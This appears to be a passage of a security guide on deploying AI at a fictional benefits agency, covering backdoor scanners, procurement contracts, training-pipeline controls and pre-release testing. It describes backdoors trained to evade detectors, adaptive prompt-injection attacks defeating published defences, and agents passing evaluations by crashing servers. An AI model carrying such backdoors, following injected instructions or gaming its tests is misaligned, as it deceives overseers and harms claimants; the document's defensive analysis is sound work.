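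Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to how the model had been trained, such as the learning rate used. Clean models also caused false alarms, because they can accidentally learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that can look and behave like planted triggers. The programme didn't cover models with more than about 7 billion weights. This helps explain why the report records perfect scores but still calls large language models an unsolved security challenge.

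Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. NIST scored removal methods by multiplying the share of the attack's success they eliminated by the share of the model's general ability they preserved. The best score on the language-model leaderboard in late 2024 was 0.52, which a method would get if, for example, it eliminated 60 per cent of the attack's success and preserved 87 per cent of the model's ability. An agency that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model should therefore discard the model.

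In February 2026, Microsoft released a scanner that looks for poisoned models without having been trained on examples of them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner prompts a model to make it repeat memorised text, cuts that text into candidate triggers, and tests each one. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output far more predictable. Part of a trigger often has the same effect, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

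*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, so even a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner works less well when the hidden behaviour varies, such as when a model writes insecure code in many different ways. It may also miss triggers that are topics instead of phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step alone on a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 sampled outputs was related to it. Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner needs the model's files, and recommends it only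 as one component of a wider defence.

Another approach is to monitor a model's answers while it is in service. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports that one such system achieved 92.5 per cent accuracy with no false positives, but it appears to have been tested on only one backdoored model.

All these figures come from backdoors whose makers weren't trying to evade the detector. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) also tested backdoors designed to evade detection. Her method compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it came from to identify a likely word from the trigger. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors, in models with fewer than 400 million weights. She then trained eight models with a penalty on the pattern her method looks for. The method missed all eight backdoors,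 which worked as well as before. This is a preprint by one researcher on small models, but a real attacker could train against any published scanner in the same way.

Khilar also cites proofs that, for particular types of network, someone who constructs a model's weights directly can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. Other theoretical work suggests that an attacker who can only poison the training data is more limited. If that is right, a dishonest publisher is more dangerous than an honest one whose training data was poisoned, and finding out who published a model may be more useful than scanning it.

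For this reason, a clean scan is weak evidence that a model is safe. If one in 1,000 models on a sharing site has a backdoor and a scanner finds 88 per cent of them, a clean result lowers the chance that a given model has a backdoor to about 1 in 8,000. But if half of the attackers test their models against the scanner first and evade it, the chance is about 1 in 1,800. A positive result is also weak evidence. A scanner that finds 88 per cent of backdoors but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models will raise about 57 false alarms for every backdoor it finds.

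The example agency should still scan the text-reading model, since a scan takes little effort and catches careless attackers, but it also needs a control that works if the scan is wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests comparing several models that do the same job. The agency could run a random sample of letters through a second text reader from an unrelated developer and have a person check every letter on which the two disagree about an income or date. A random sample would probably miss a trigger that appears on only a few letters, so the agency should also compare the two readers on every letter attached to a large payment. Two readers built from the same parent model could share a backdoor, and the bill of materials should show whether they have a common parent.

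### Why CISA treats "open source" AI differently

On 30 July 2026 CISA published *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices*, a guide for federal agencies. An order by President Biden, which President Trump later amended, required the guide, according to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*.

The guide's advice on ordinary software resembles the example agency's intake process. Agencies should formally review an open source tool before adopting it (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*). They should choose projects with active maintainers, keep an inventory of what they depend on, patch quickly, and replace software that is no longer supported (Help Net Security, *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*). When a contractor writes custom code, the government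 should keep the right to reuse and modify it. The example agency would need that right if it replaced the firm that runs its training servers.

CISA also encourages agencies to contribute fixes. The volunteers who maintain a library have no contract with the agency, so if a flaw matters more to the agency than to them, the agency may have to write the fix itself.

When a developer publishes only a model's weights, buyers can't check the developer's claims as they could by reading open source code. The weights are billions of numbers, and an engineer can't work out what the model learned, or from which documents, by reading them. CISA therefore advises agencies not to classify an AI system as open source, for risk management, until they have verified that its key components, including the training data, are transparent. If that information is missing, they should treat the system as proprietary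 software with incomplete provenance and apply stricter risk management.

By this test, most well-known downloadable models are not open source, because their developers don't publish the training data. The text-reading model also fails, because it was trained on 2 million pages from unnamed sources. The agency can still use it, but shouldn't shorten its review just because the download page calls the model "open".

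CISA's rule is sound about provenance but could mislead a buyer about control. An agency can hash a downloaded model's files, scan them, cut them off from the network and keep the same version for years. It can do none of this with a model behind a supplier's API. A security team would overlook these advantages if it read "treat it as proprietary" to mean that the two are equally risky. Published training data is also less useful for vetting when the dataset is very large. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and a reviewer is unlikely to find them by reading through a collection of billions.

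### Contract terms for a model the agency can't inspect

The agency knows even less about the language model behind its assistant. Since January 2026 no government-wide rule has required suppliers to attest to their security practices, so any such requirement has to come from the contract. The allied guidance suggests audit rights, continuity requirements, separate cloud locations, a written division of responsibilities and restrictions on using customer data for training. It also tells buyers to ensure that suppliers report incidents when they discover them. It supplies no wording or deadlines, so the fictional agency set the periods below itself.

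| Term | What the agency asks for | What it can do if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Government data | No training on documents, prompts or summaries; deletion after 30 days | Choose another supplier; US federal agencies need explicit consent terms anyway |
| Audit | Access to security evidence once a year and after any incident | Accept a recent independent audit that covers this service |
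| Model changes | 60 days' notice, early access and a fixed version until then | Run the same 500 test documents every day and compare the summaries |
| Incident notice | 24 hours from first suspicion, including incidents at subcontractors | Send less data |
| Logs | A year of records, delivered within a day of a request | Record every request and answer on its own side |
| Exit | Return and deletion of data; 90 days of continued service | Keep prompts and tests in a form that works elsewhere, and try a second supplier once a year |

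If the contract starts the incident-notice period when the supplier "confirms" a breach, the supplier can investigate for months and still comply. The agency should instead start the period when the supplier reasonably suspects a breach, and accept that some early warnings will be mistaken. The section on exercises and real incidents describes a Medicare case in which notice came late. A ban on "training" may also let the supplier keep documents for other purposes, such as improving its abuse filters, so the contract should list the permitted uses and exclude everything else.

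The agency has little bargaining power by itself. If each of its 100,000 daily documents contains 2,000 tokens and the supplier charges $1 per million tokens read, the agency pays $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. A supplier with billions in revenue won't rewrite its standard terms for that amount, and its sales staff may not be allowed to discuss them.

A central purchasing body that buys for the whole government has a much better chance of getting suppliers to accept its terms, because it spends far more and can refuse a deal on behalf of every agency. Binding rules help even a small buyer. When a federal agency asks for the data term in OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, the supplier knows that the agency can't sign without it and that competitors face the same demand.

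Standard clauses on secure software development would extend this to other terms. US officials have drafted some for federal contracts but were "still resolving issues" with them, according to JD Supra's *Recent Inquiry from Senate Intelligence Committee Chair Puts Spotlight on Security Concerns*. The European Union has gone further by putting some duties into law. From 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act is due to require makers of certain hardware and software to report vulnerabilities, whether or not a customer has negotiated for this.

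The agency has the most influence while several suppliers are competing and the least once its caseworkers depend on the assistant, so purchasing staff and their security colleagues have to discuss the software before anyone signs a contract. CISA has published a list of questions that purchasing staff can use to start that discussion, though it covers third-party software in general.

If the agency can win only one concession, it should choose a requirement that the supplier notify it of incidents. Without the supplier's help, the agency can test for model changes, keep its own logs and prepare to leave, but it can't detect the theft of claimants' documents from the supplier's servers.

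## Protecting the development and training environment

The example agency can't see how its supplier built the assistant's language model, but it builds the claims classifier itself. Data scientists write the code, an automated system packages it, and the contractor's servers train the classifier. An intruder at any of these steps could steal the claims or change the classifier before anyone tests it.

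| Place | Usual weakness | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks, in which data scientists run code piece by piece and see the results beside it | Saved results contain claimants' details or passwords | Use masked claims; clear the results before sharing |
| Code repository, the shared store of code and its history | One person can change the training code unnoticed | A second person approves every change |
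| Automated build system, which assembles code and libraries into a package | It holds keys to many other systems | A clean machine for each build; keys that expire |
| Experiment tracker, which records the settings and results of each run | Anyone on the internal network can reach it | An isolated network; prompt updates |
| Cluster of accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of machine learning | Several customers share the machines | Separate accounts for each job; no internet access |
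| Weight store | Extra copies build up on laptops and in backups | One store, with a log of every copy |

### Accounts and keys

The agency created a separate training account when it implemented AC-06 and reserves that account for automated jobs. If data scientists used it to restart failed jobs, the log would show that the account had read the claims but not who was using it. Each data scientist has a personal account that can request a training run but can't read the claims the run uses. Anyone who needs real claims to investigate an error gets access for one day.

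A training job has to log in to the claims database. Pasting a password into the code is the quickest way to do this, but it exposes the password to everyone who can read the repository. Deleting the line later leaves the password in earlier versions, so the agency would have to revoke it. Security specialists make similar mistakes, as CISA's own exposed credentials show (see the section on exercises and real incidents).

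Short-lived credentials remove the need for a stored password. When a job starts, the build system confirms the job's identity to a credential service, which issues a key for that job alone. If training takes four hours, the key might last six. A thief who finds the key in an old log can't use it because it has expired, whereas a stolen password that staff change once a year will work for another six months on average. But an intruder who is already inside the running job can use the key immediately, and some of the intrusions in the FBI's November alert took less than three hours. The credential service also becomes a valuable target, so it needs the strictest access rules.

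The training servers can reach only the signed claims, the weight store and an internal collection of approved libraries. If one of those libraries is malicious, it has no way to send claims to an outsider.

### Flaws in an experiment tracker

MLflow is an open source experiment tracker that many data science teams use. Versions before 3.8.0 had a default login written into a settings file, according to *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database. An attacker who used that login could run code as the administrator, according to *CVE-2026-2635 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. Updating the software fixes this, but administrators should also replace any default password before they connect a product to a network.

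Another flaw affected teams that had switched on MLflow's login feature. The software combined two web frameworks that handle logins differently, and one of them checked logins for only one group of web addresses. According to NVD, anyone who could reach the server could submit jobs, read their results and insert false records into experiments without logging in. Version 3.10.0 fixed the flaw.

The maintainers released that version on 20 February 2026, but the flaw did not appear in the public catalogue until 15 May, according to *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* by the security company CrowdSec. CrowdSec recorded the first attempted attack on 20 July, but it could have missed earlier attempts because it released its detection rule only on 24 June. A team that waited for the catalogue entry before updating would have run the flawed version for 12 weeks after that release. The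 example agency installs new releases every month, so it would have been protected well before the first recorded attack. It also keeps the tracker on the isolated network in case the tracker's login fails again.

MLflow 3.10.0 also added a missing permission check. Without it, one user could overwrite another's stored models, as Lutra Security's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) describes. The agency therefore doesn't rely on the tracker to show that a model is the one the training job produced.

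### One training run, from commit to stored weights

Suppose a data scientist changes how the classifier treats claims with no recorded income. Her change passes through six hand-overs before the new weights reach the approved store:

1. She commits the change, which means saving it to the repository under her own name. Software scans it for passwords, and a colleague reads and approves it.
2. The build system takes the approved version and combines it with libraries from the internal collection. It stops if the hash of any library differs from the one on the team's list.
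3. The cluster receives the finished package and checks its hash and signature before running it.
4. The training account copies the month's claims and checks the claims division's signature on them (see the section on securing data).
5. The job writes the new weights to the holding area. The build system hashes them and signs a record of how the job made them.
6. After the test team has finished, IT operations checks that the record is complete and that the weights still have the hash the testers saw. It then moves them to the approved store.

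*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what the record of a training job should contain: the versions and hashes of the data, the code, the software environment, the training settings and random seeds, the type of hardware, the start and end times, and the hashes of the logs and the finished model. Developers can write the record in the format of in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain (*Sentry*, 2025). If a library later turns out to be malicious, the agency can search its records for every model trained with it.

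Tan and colleagues also propose a gate that automatically checks these records and allows, quarantines or blocks each model. They made the proposal in a position paper and had not measured how much the gate would delay staff or how many harmless models it would stop.

A signed record can still be incomplete. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) points out that software that reuses earlier results needs a complete list of what those results depended on, and that such lists are often wrong. For example, the training code might read an unlisted table of postcodes from a shared drive. If someone changed the table, the record would still show the same code and data. The isolated network helps because a job that tries to read an unlisted file will fail, and someone will have to add the file to the list.

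The record can also be false. The contractor administrator who can write to every area could alter the training program while it runs, and the build system would sign the result. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that uses trusted hardware to collect records, which makes them harder to falsify.

A cheaper check is to repeat the training. The classifier is small enough for the agency to retrain on its own server every few months, using the same code, data and random seeds. It can then compare how the original and retrained models rank 10,000 test claims. Small numerical differences might move three unrelated claims from the low group to the high group. If 40 claims move and all of them come from one landlord's tenants, the agency should investigate. Repeating the training won't reveal poisoned data or a malicious change that a colleague approved, because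 both runs would include them.

### NIST's draft on AI data centres

NIST published a draft analysis of AI data centres, SP 800-239, in July 2026, and comments closed on 25 September. In it, Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, divide a data centre's computing environment into four zones:

- The access zone connects the centre to outside networks and checks who is coming in.
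- The computing zone prepares data, trains models and runs them.
- The storage zone holds datasets and models.
- The management zone contains the tools that administrators use to configure and monitor everything else.

The layout comes from NIST's earlier work on high-performance computing, the large systems that scientists use for simulations. AI data centres have many more accelerators, work with less precise numbers to save time and memory, and often keep raw text, images and video in object storage, which scales more cheaply than ordinary file systems. The most important difference for security is that the access zone in an AI data centre also has a gateway for requests from outside applications and exchanges datasets with other organisations. The extra traffic exposes the zone to more attacks and gives the management zone more to monitor.

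Guo and Tomlinson describe several threats that the example agency could overlook. An accelerator may keep one customer's data in its memory after a job ends, where the next customer can read it. Servers contain small control chips that let administrators restart them remotely. These chips work below the operating system, so an intruder who takes one over can remain after staff reinstall the software. A defective processor can return a wrong result without reporting an error, which could look like tampering. The agency's repeated training run might catch such a fault if it uses different hardware.

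The draft describes a three-way "trust dilemma". Tenants want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators have to protect the data centre from both groups' code. A legal analysis published by Mondaq reads this as shared responsibility, but notes that the recommended measures put more emphasis on operators. The draft does not list each party's duties, so the agency divides them in its own contracts:

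| Role | Who holds it for the classifier | Who holds it for the assistant | Duties the agency assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The contractor | The supplier, or a cloud company it pays | Clear accelerator memory between jobs; isolate customers; update the control chips |
| Tenant | The agency | The agency, as a user of the service | Manage its own accounts and keys; send only the data the task needs |
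| Model owner | The agency | The supplier | Sign the weights; decide who may copy them; approve each release |

The agency is both tenant and model owner for its classifier, so it can't blame a supplier if someone releases the wrong weights. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person confirm the version, permissions and approvals before a model goes into production. The agency's IT operations team already does this.

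They also recommend confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated from the operator's staff during processing. This could stop the contractor's administrator from reading claims or weights during training, but it would not show that the training code was sound.

SP 800-239 is an analysis that sets no requirements, and it leaves buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and personnel to other work. It could still become important, because some government contracts include earlier NIST publications. A European specification, ETSI TS 104 033, is more concrete. It prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have complete control of a machine, and calls for isolation between customers who share an accelerator, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). The agency can put both rules in its next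 contract without waiting for NIST.

### When weights are worth protecting from theft

Much of the current vocabulary for protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research institute. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal the weights of advanced models, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
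|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control; multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers; monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying difficult; approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state attackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
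| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The strictest version of these protections |

RAND intended the levels to inform security teams, not to serve as a compliance standard. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Practice may lag behind it, as the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said that AI laboratories sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' laptops.

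Few public bodies need SL4 or SL5 for their weights. RAND excluded models whose weights are not critical to secure and sees no value in guarding individual copies of a model that anyone can download. The example agency's text-reading model is public, so a thief gains nothing by copying it. The agency still has to stop anyone from altering its copy, which the hash check does.

Stolen classifier weights could reveal details of past claimants and let a fraud ring test false claims in private. Monthly retraining gradually makes a stolen copy less useful to the fraud ring, but it doesn't make the exposed personal details less sensitive. A foreign intelligence service would probably prefer the claims themselves, which are on the same servers during training. Expensive protection for the weights would achieve little if the claims were easier to steal.

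Some of RAND's measures also depend on the model being large. Suppose hardware lets only 10 gigabytes leave the weight store each day. Copying a one-terabyte language model would take 100 days, which gives the security team time to notice, but copying a 50-megabyte classifier would take about seven minutes.

The agency's more likely thieves are a bribed employee or someone at the contractor. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The agency therefore adopts SL2 and adds two measures from SL3: two people must approve any copying of the weights, and someone regularly reviews the access log. It encrypts the stored weights and keeps the keys in a separate system that the contractor's administrators can't reach. Without confidential computing, the agency still has to trust the contractor during training, when the weights are normally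 unencrypted in memory. It also needs to limit queries, because an attacker can copy a model by collecting its answers (see the section on securing the model in service).

A public body should aim for a higher level of security if it trains a model on classified records or builds one whose abilities could endanger the public. It should set that level before training starts, because it can't recall a stolen copy of the model.

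### What the controls cost

Each of these controls gives staff a reason to work around it. A data scientist who waits three days for access may ask a colleague to email the file, which leaves copies in two mailboxes where no log tracks them.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in machine learning teams, and the indirect evidence comes from people who run large computing systems. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), most of them from national laboratories, defence bodies and universities, adapted 60 controls to write NIST's security overlay for high-performance computing, which they describe as "performance-conscious". Thiergart and colleagues likewise call for "productivity-optimised" security standards, even for defending against the most capable attackers. Experienced operators seem to expect slow controls to cause problems, but this doesn't show how much delay the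 agency's own staff will tolerate.

The agency can check whether staff are avoiding the controls by recording how long they wait for access, counting requests for exceptions, and searching laptops for claims files and model weights. A rise in waiting times followed by more of these files on laptops would suggest that they are. Staff will hide the files more carefully unless they know about the search and can report a slow process without punishment, so the agency should ensure both.

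The team can also apply the strictest controls to fewer runs. If six data scientists started 20 experiments a day between them and waited 15 minutes for each approval, they would lose five hours a day. If they experiment on invented or masked claims in a separate area, only the monthly run on real claims needs approval. However, some errors appear only with real claims, so the team will discover them later, when there is less time to fix them before release.

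## Testing a model before release

Each monthly training run leaves a new classifier in the example agency's holding area. Before IT operations releases it, the test team measures how well it ranks claims, how easily someone could mislead it and how much it reveals about past claimants. The team also tests the assistant, but can only do so by sending documents to the supplier's model and studying the answers.

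### Accuracy, robustness and leakage

The team first measures accuracy on held-out data, which are claims left out of training. It holds back the most recent claims instead of a random selection because the classifier will have to rank future claims. As in training, the team uses only claims that caseworkers fully examined, including the random sample of low-ranked ones.

A model can have high accuracy and still be useless. If 4 per cent of claims are false, a classifier that ranks every claim low is right 96 per cent of the time and finds no fraud. The team therefore reports separately how many false claims and how many sound claims rank high, and breaks both figures down by group. Suppose 18 per cent of sound test claims rank high (1,800 of 10,000), but 40 per cent of those from seasonal workers do (80 of 200). Honest seasonal workers would face the delay of a full review more than twice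 as often as other honest claimants. With only 200 claims, the true rate for seasonal workers could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 47 per cent, still far above 18. Scores for language models need similar margins of error, and NIST has proposed statistical methods for estimating them and demonstrated the methods on results from 22 models.

The team then alters claims in ways that shouldn't change their ranking, such as rewording a job title or attaching the documents in a different order. Robust accuracy is the share of test claims that the model ranks correctly in every version the testers allow:

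robust accuracy = claims ranked correctly in every permitted version ÷ all claims tested

Suppose the classifier ranks 820 of 1,000 claims correctly as filed, but only 690 correctly in all 20 altered versions the team tries. Its ordinary accuracy is 82 per cent and its robust accuracy is 69 per cent. Even 69 per cent may be too high, because a 21st version might change more rankings. The testers also have to agree on which alterations should leave a claim's ranking unchanged. If they lower the income on a claim, for example, its ranking may need to change.

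Leakage means a model reveals records from its training data. To measure it, testers take 1,000 claims from the training set and 1,000 similar claims from outside it, and try to tell them apart by the classifier's scores. Suppose they correctly pick out 40 training claims, with one false alarm, and label all the rest as outsiders. They are right about 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, but they have exposed 40 people. The number of records they can identify with confidence is a more useful measure than their average accuracy.

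Test material can also leak into a supplier's training data, and the model then scores well because it has memorised the answers. In July NIST (2026) began a voluntary programme that tests models on data it keeps out of their training. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the first three tasks involve images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks won't show how well a model reads payslips. The agency writes its own test documents and relies on its contract to stop the supplier from training on them.

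### Testing the whole service

The main security metric for the assistant is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. It depends heavily on what the testers count as a success. If they hide instructions in 500 invented documents and 20 of the summaries contain a wrong income or date, the model's attack success rate is 4 per cent. If caseworkers then check the originals, as the threat model requires, and catch 15 of the 20 errors, five remain and the rate for the whole service is 1 per cent.

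To get the second figure, the team has to test a copy of the real service, with the same portal, prompts, accounts and caseworker screens. *CheckMate x Advai* (2025), a Singapore case study from the AI Verify Foundation, found that ready-made benchmarks were not a strong indicator of an application's overall robustness. Design also mattered, and one way to make the application more resilient was to restrict what users could enter and what the system could return.

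To test permissions, the team tries to make the assistant fetch another claimant's file, then logs in with the assistant's account and tries to open the file by hand. If the account can open it, the agency has to restrict the account's access, even if the model refused every request. If the assistant can use tools, the testers also have to record every action it takes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent testing, told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that checking the final result can miss a huge mistake made along the way.

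With automatic scoring, an agent can also pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the past test logs of CAISI, the NIST centre since renamed CAISSI. On one internal benchmark, agents were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw, but in at least 4.8 per cent of the logs they succeeded by crashing the server instead. The rates for two other benchmarks were 0.3 per cent or lower. These benchmarks tested skill rather than resistance to attack, but the same thing could happen in the agency's tests. A program that checks only income and dates would pass a summary that left out a disability, so someone should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

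### What a clean test proves

Suppose the team runs 300 ordinary test claims through the service and finds no serious error. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 per cent, or 100 of the agency's 10,000 claims a day. The true rate may be much lower, but a test of this size can't show that. To lower the bound to ten claims a day, the team needs 3,000 clean trials. At two minutes each, a caseworker would need 100 hours to check them.

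If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. The team can't return to 1 per cent by repairing the fault and counting the trial as a pass, because nobody has tested the repaired system. Similar trials also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. If the team made all 300 claims from ten templates, it may have learned little more than it would have from ten trials.

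### Attackers who adapt

The bound applies only if future claims resemble the tested ones and all are equally likely to fail. An attacker breaks both conditions by using the result of each attempt to choose the next. Suppose one wording in 1,000 reliably misleads the assistant. A team that tries 300 wordings at random has a 74 per cent chance of finding no failures. An attacker who tries 20 a day will find a misleading wording after about 50 days on average, and can then use it in every letter and succeed nearly every time, even though the average failure rate across all wordings is still 0.1 per cent.

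Claimants don't see the assistant's summaries, which makes this kind of search harder, but a fraud ring could practise on the same supplier's model through an ordinary account.

With help from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI measured how much adapting attacks matters. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did office tasks in a simulated workplace while reading material that contained hostile instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from the two institutes then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside, where the best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the agency's system.

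CAISI also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so the remaining failures were probably concentrated in tasks where the attacks rarely work. CAISI suggests looking at the success rate for each task, because an average can give sending a harmless email the same weight as running a malicious program.

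Defences that look strong against a fixed set of attacks can fail against attacks adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Against adapted attacks, the rate was above 90 per cent for most of them. For two defences that rely on how the prompt is laid out, it rose from as low as 1 per cent with fixed attacks to above 95 per cent. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, which many fraudsters lack. But they also ran a contest in which more than 500 people beat the defences in every scenario.

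*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger competition, which tested commercial models. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, or one success per 200 attempts on average, to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

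Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to trigger. Both of those models also have successors, so the rates are not forecasts for the example agency. The organisers have rerun the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

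CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack, so the agency can't assume that the best model for summaries is also the safest. It also reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Testers who want reusable attacks should therefore develop them against the most resistant model they can get.

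The agency keeps its fixed tests, because a model that fails a known attack isn't ready for release. It also gives two testers five days to attack each new version of the assistant, and lets them change their approach after every result.

### Government testing programmes

NIST's free Dioptra platform could run many of the classifier's tests. The NCCoE, NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, says engineers can swap in different datasets, models, attacks and defences. The version released in July 2024 also records where every element of an experiment came from so that others can repeat it, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. The agency could therefore run the same tests on each month's classifier and compare the results. NIST intends the platform for developers, buyers and auditors, but this isn't evidence that it has improved any agency's security.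 Dioptra also can't replace the two testers, because its stored collection of attacks is a fixed test.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has moved from defending models in the laboratory to testing complete systems in use. Its earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed defences against deceptive inputs and tools for evaluating them. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes its newer programme, SABER, a 24-month effort to build a red team that repeatedly attacks autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in battlefield conditions. DARPA started SABER because researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks under tightly controlled conditions, and *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* calls the operational risks "largely unknown". Laboratory attacks might fail in the field, or an enemy might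 combine them with ordinary hacking and do more damage. Both documents describe plans, not results, but a benefits agency has the same reason to test its whole service.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, has published audits of individual AI tools through IQT Labs. Its audit of a deepfake detector covered ethics, bias, user experience and cybersecurity, and checked whether anyone had tested every layer of the system, from the software to the model (IQT Labs' *AI Assurance* describes the security work). When the team audited RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, it expected to find bias. It also found a previously unknown security hole in software that millions of people used, which took seven weeks to resolve, according to IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa*. A team that tested only the model's answers would probably have missed it. IQT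 Labs' *Five key lessons for auditing AI* recommends including designers and lawyers in audits, because data scientists with similar backgrounds can talk themselves out of legitimate concerns. The auditors chose these individual cases, so they can't show how often such problems occur.

The agency would gain most from government test results on its supplier's model, but it is unlikely to get them. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These evaluations focus on national security, and developers often supply models with weakened safeguards, so the results may not describe the product that the agency buys. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. Its budget of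 $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Later in November the centre issued draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but this covers evaluation methods rather than results for particular models.

Published guidance on testing methods also has gaps. A July document on good testing practice from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, omits red-teaming and tests of agents. CAISI has also partnered with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, on ways to evaluate AI systems (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). That work may eventually help buyers more than the national security tests do.

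### The release decision

The agency sets its thresholds before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team with a deadline will be tempted to pass a model that narrowly fails. The thresholds below are the fictional agency's own choices, and another public body could reasonably set different ones.

| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Classifier: false claims ranked high | At least 65 per cent |
| Classifier: sound claims ranked high | No group above 1.5 times the overall rate |
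| Classifier: robust accuracy | At most 10 points below ordinary accuracy |
| Classifier: leakage | At most 5 of 1,000 training claims identified |
| Assistant: 3,000 ordinary claims | No wrong income or date reaches a decision |
| Assistant: five days of adaptive attack | No access to another claimant's file; no attack gets past a caseworker in more than one of ten repeats |

The test in the last row is based on the best attack the testers find, because a real attacker would reuse that attack. The classifier in the earlier examples fails the tests for seasonal workers, robust accuracy and leakage, so it stays in the holding area and last month's classifier remains in service.

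The head of the test team signs the results, and nobody who built the model can overrule her. IT operations can release a monthly classifier that meets every threshold, but only the deputy director for benefits can accept the risk of releasing one that misses a threshold. Larger changes go back to the official who granted the authorisation to operate.

Near misses need their own rule. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the assistant request another claimant's file, and the test records no breach only because the document store is down for maintenance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, excludes this case because an attacker wrote the instruction, but it is still a useful model. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it counts an event as a near miss if the event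 created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident, and it advises starting or resuming work only when leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment. The agency applies the same rule to prompt injection, so after a near miss it stops the release, finds the cause and repeats the whole test with new attacks.

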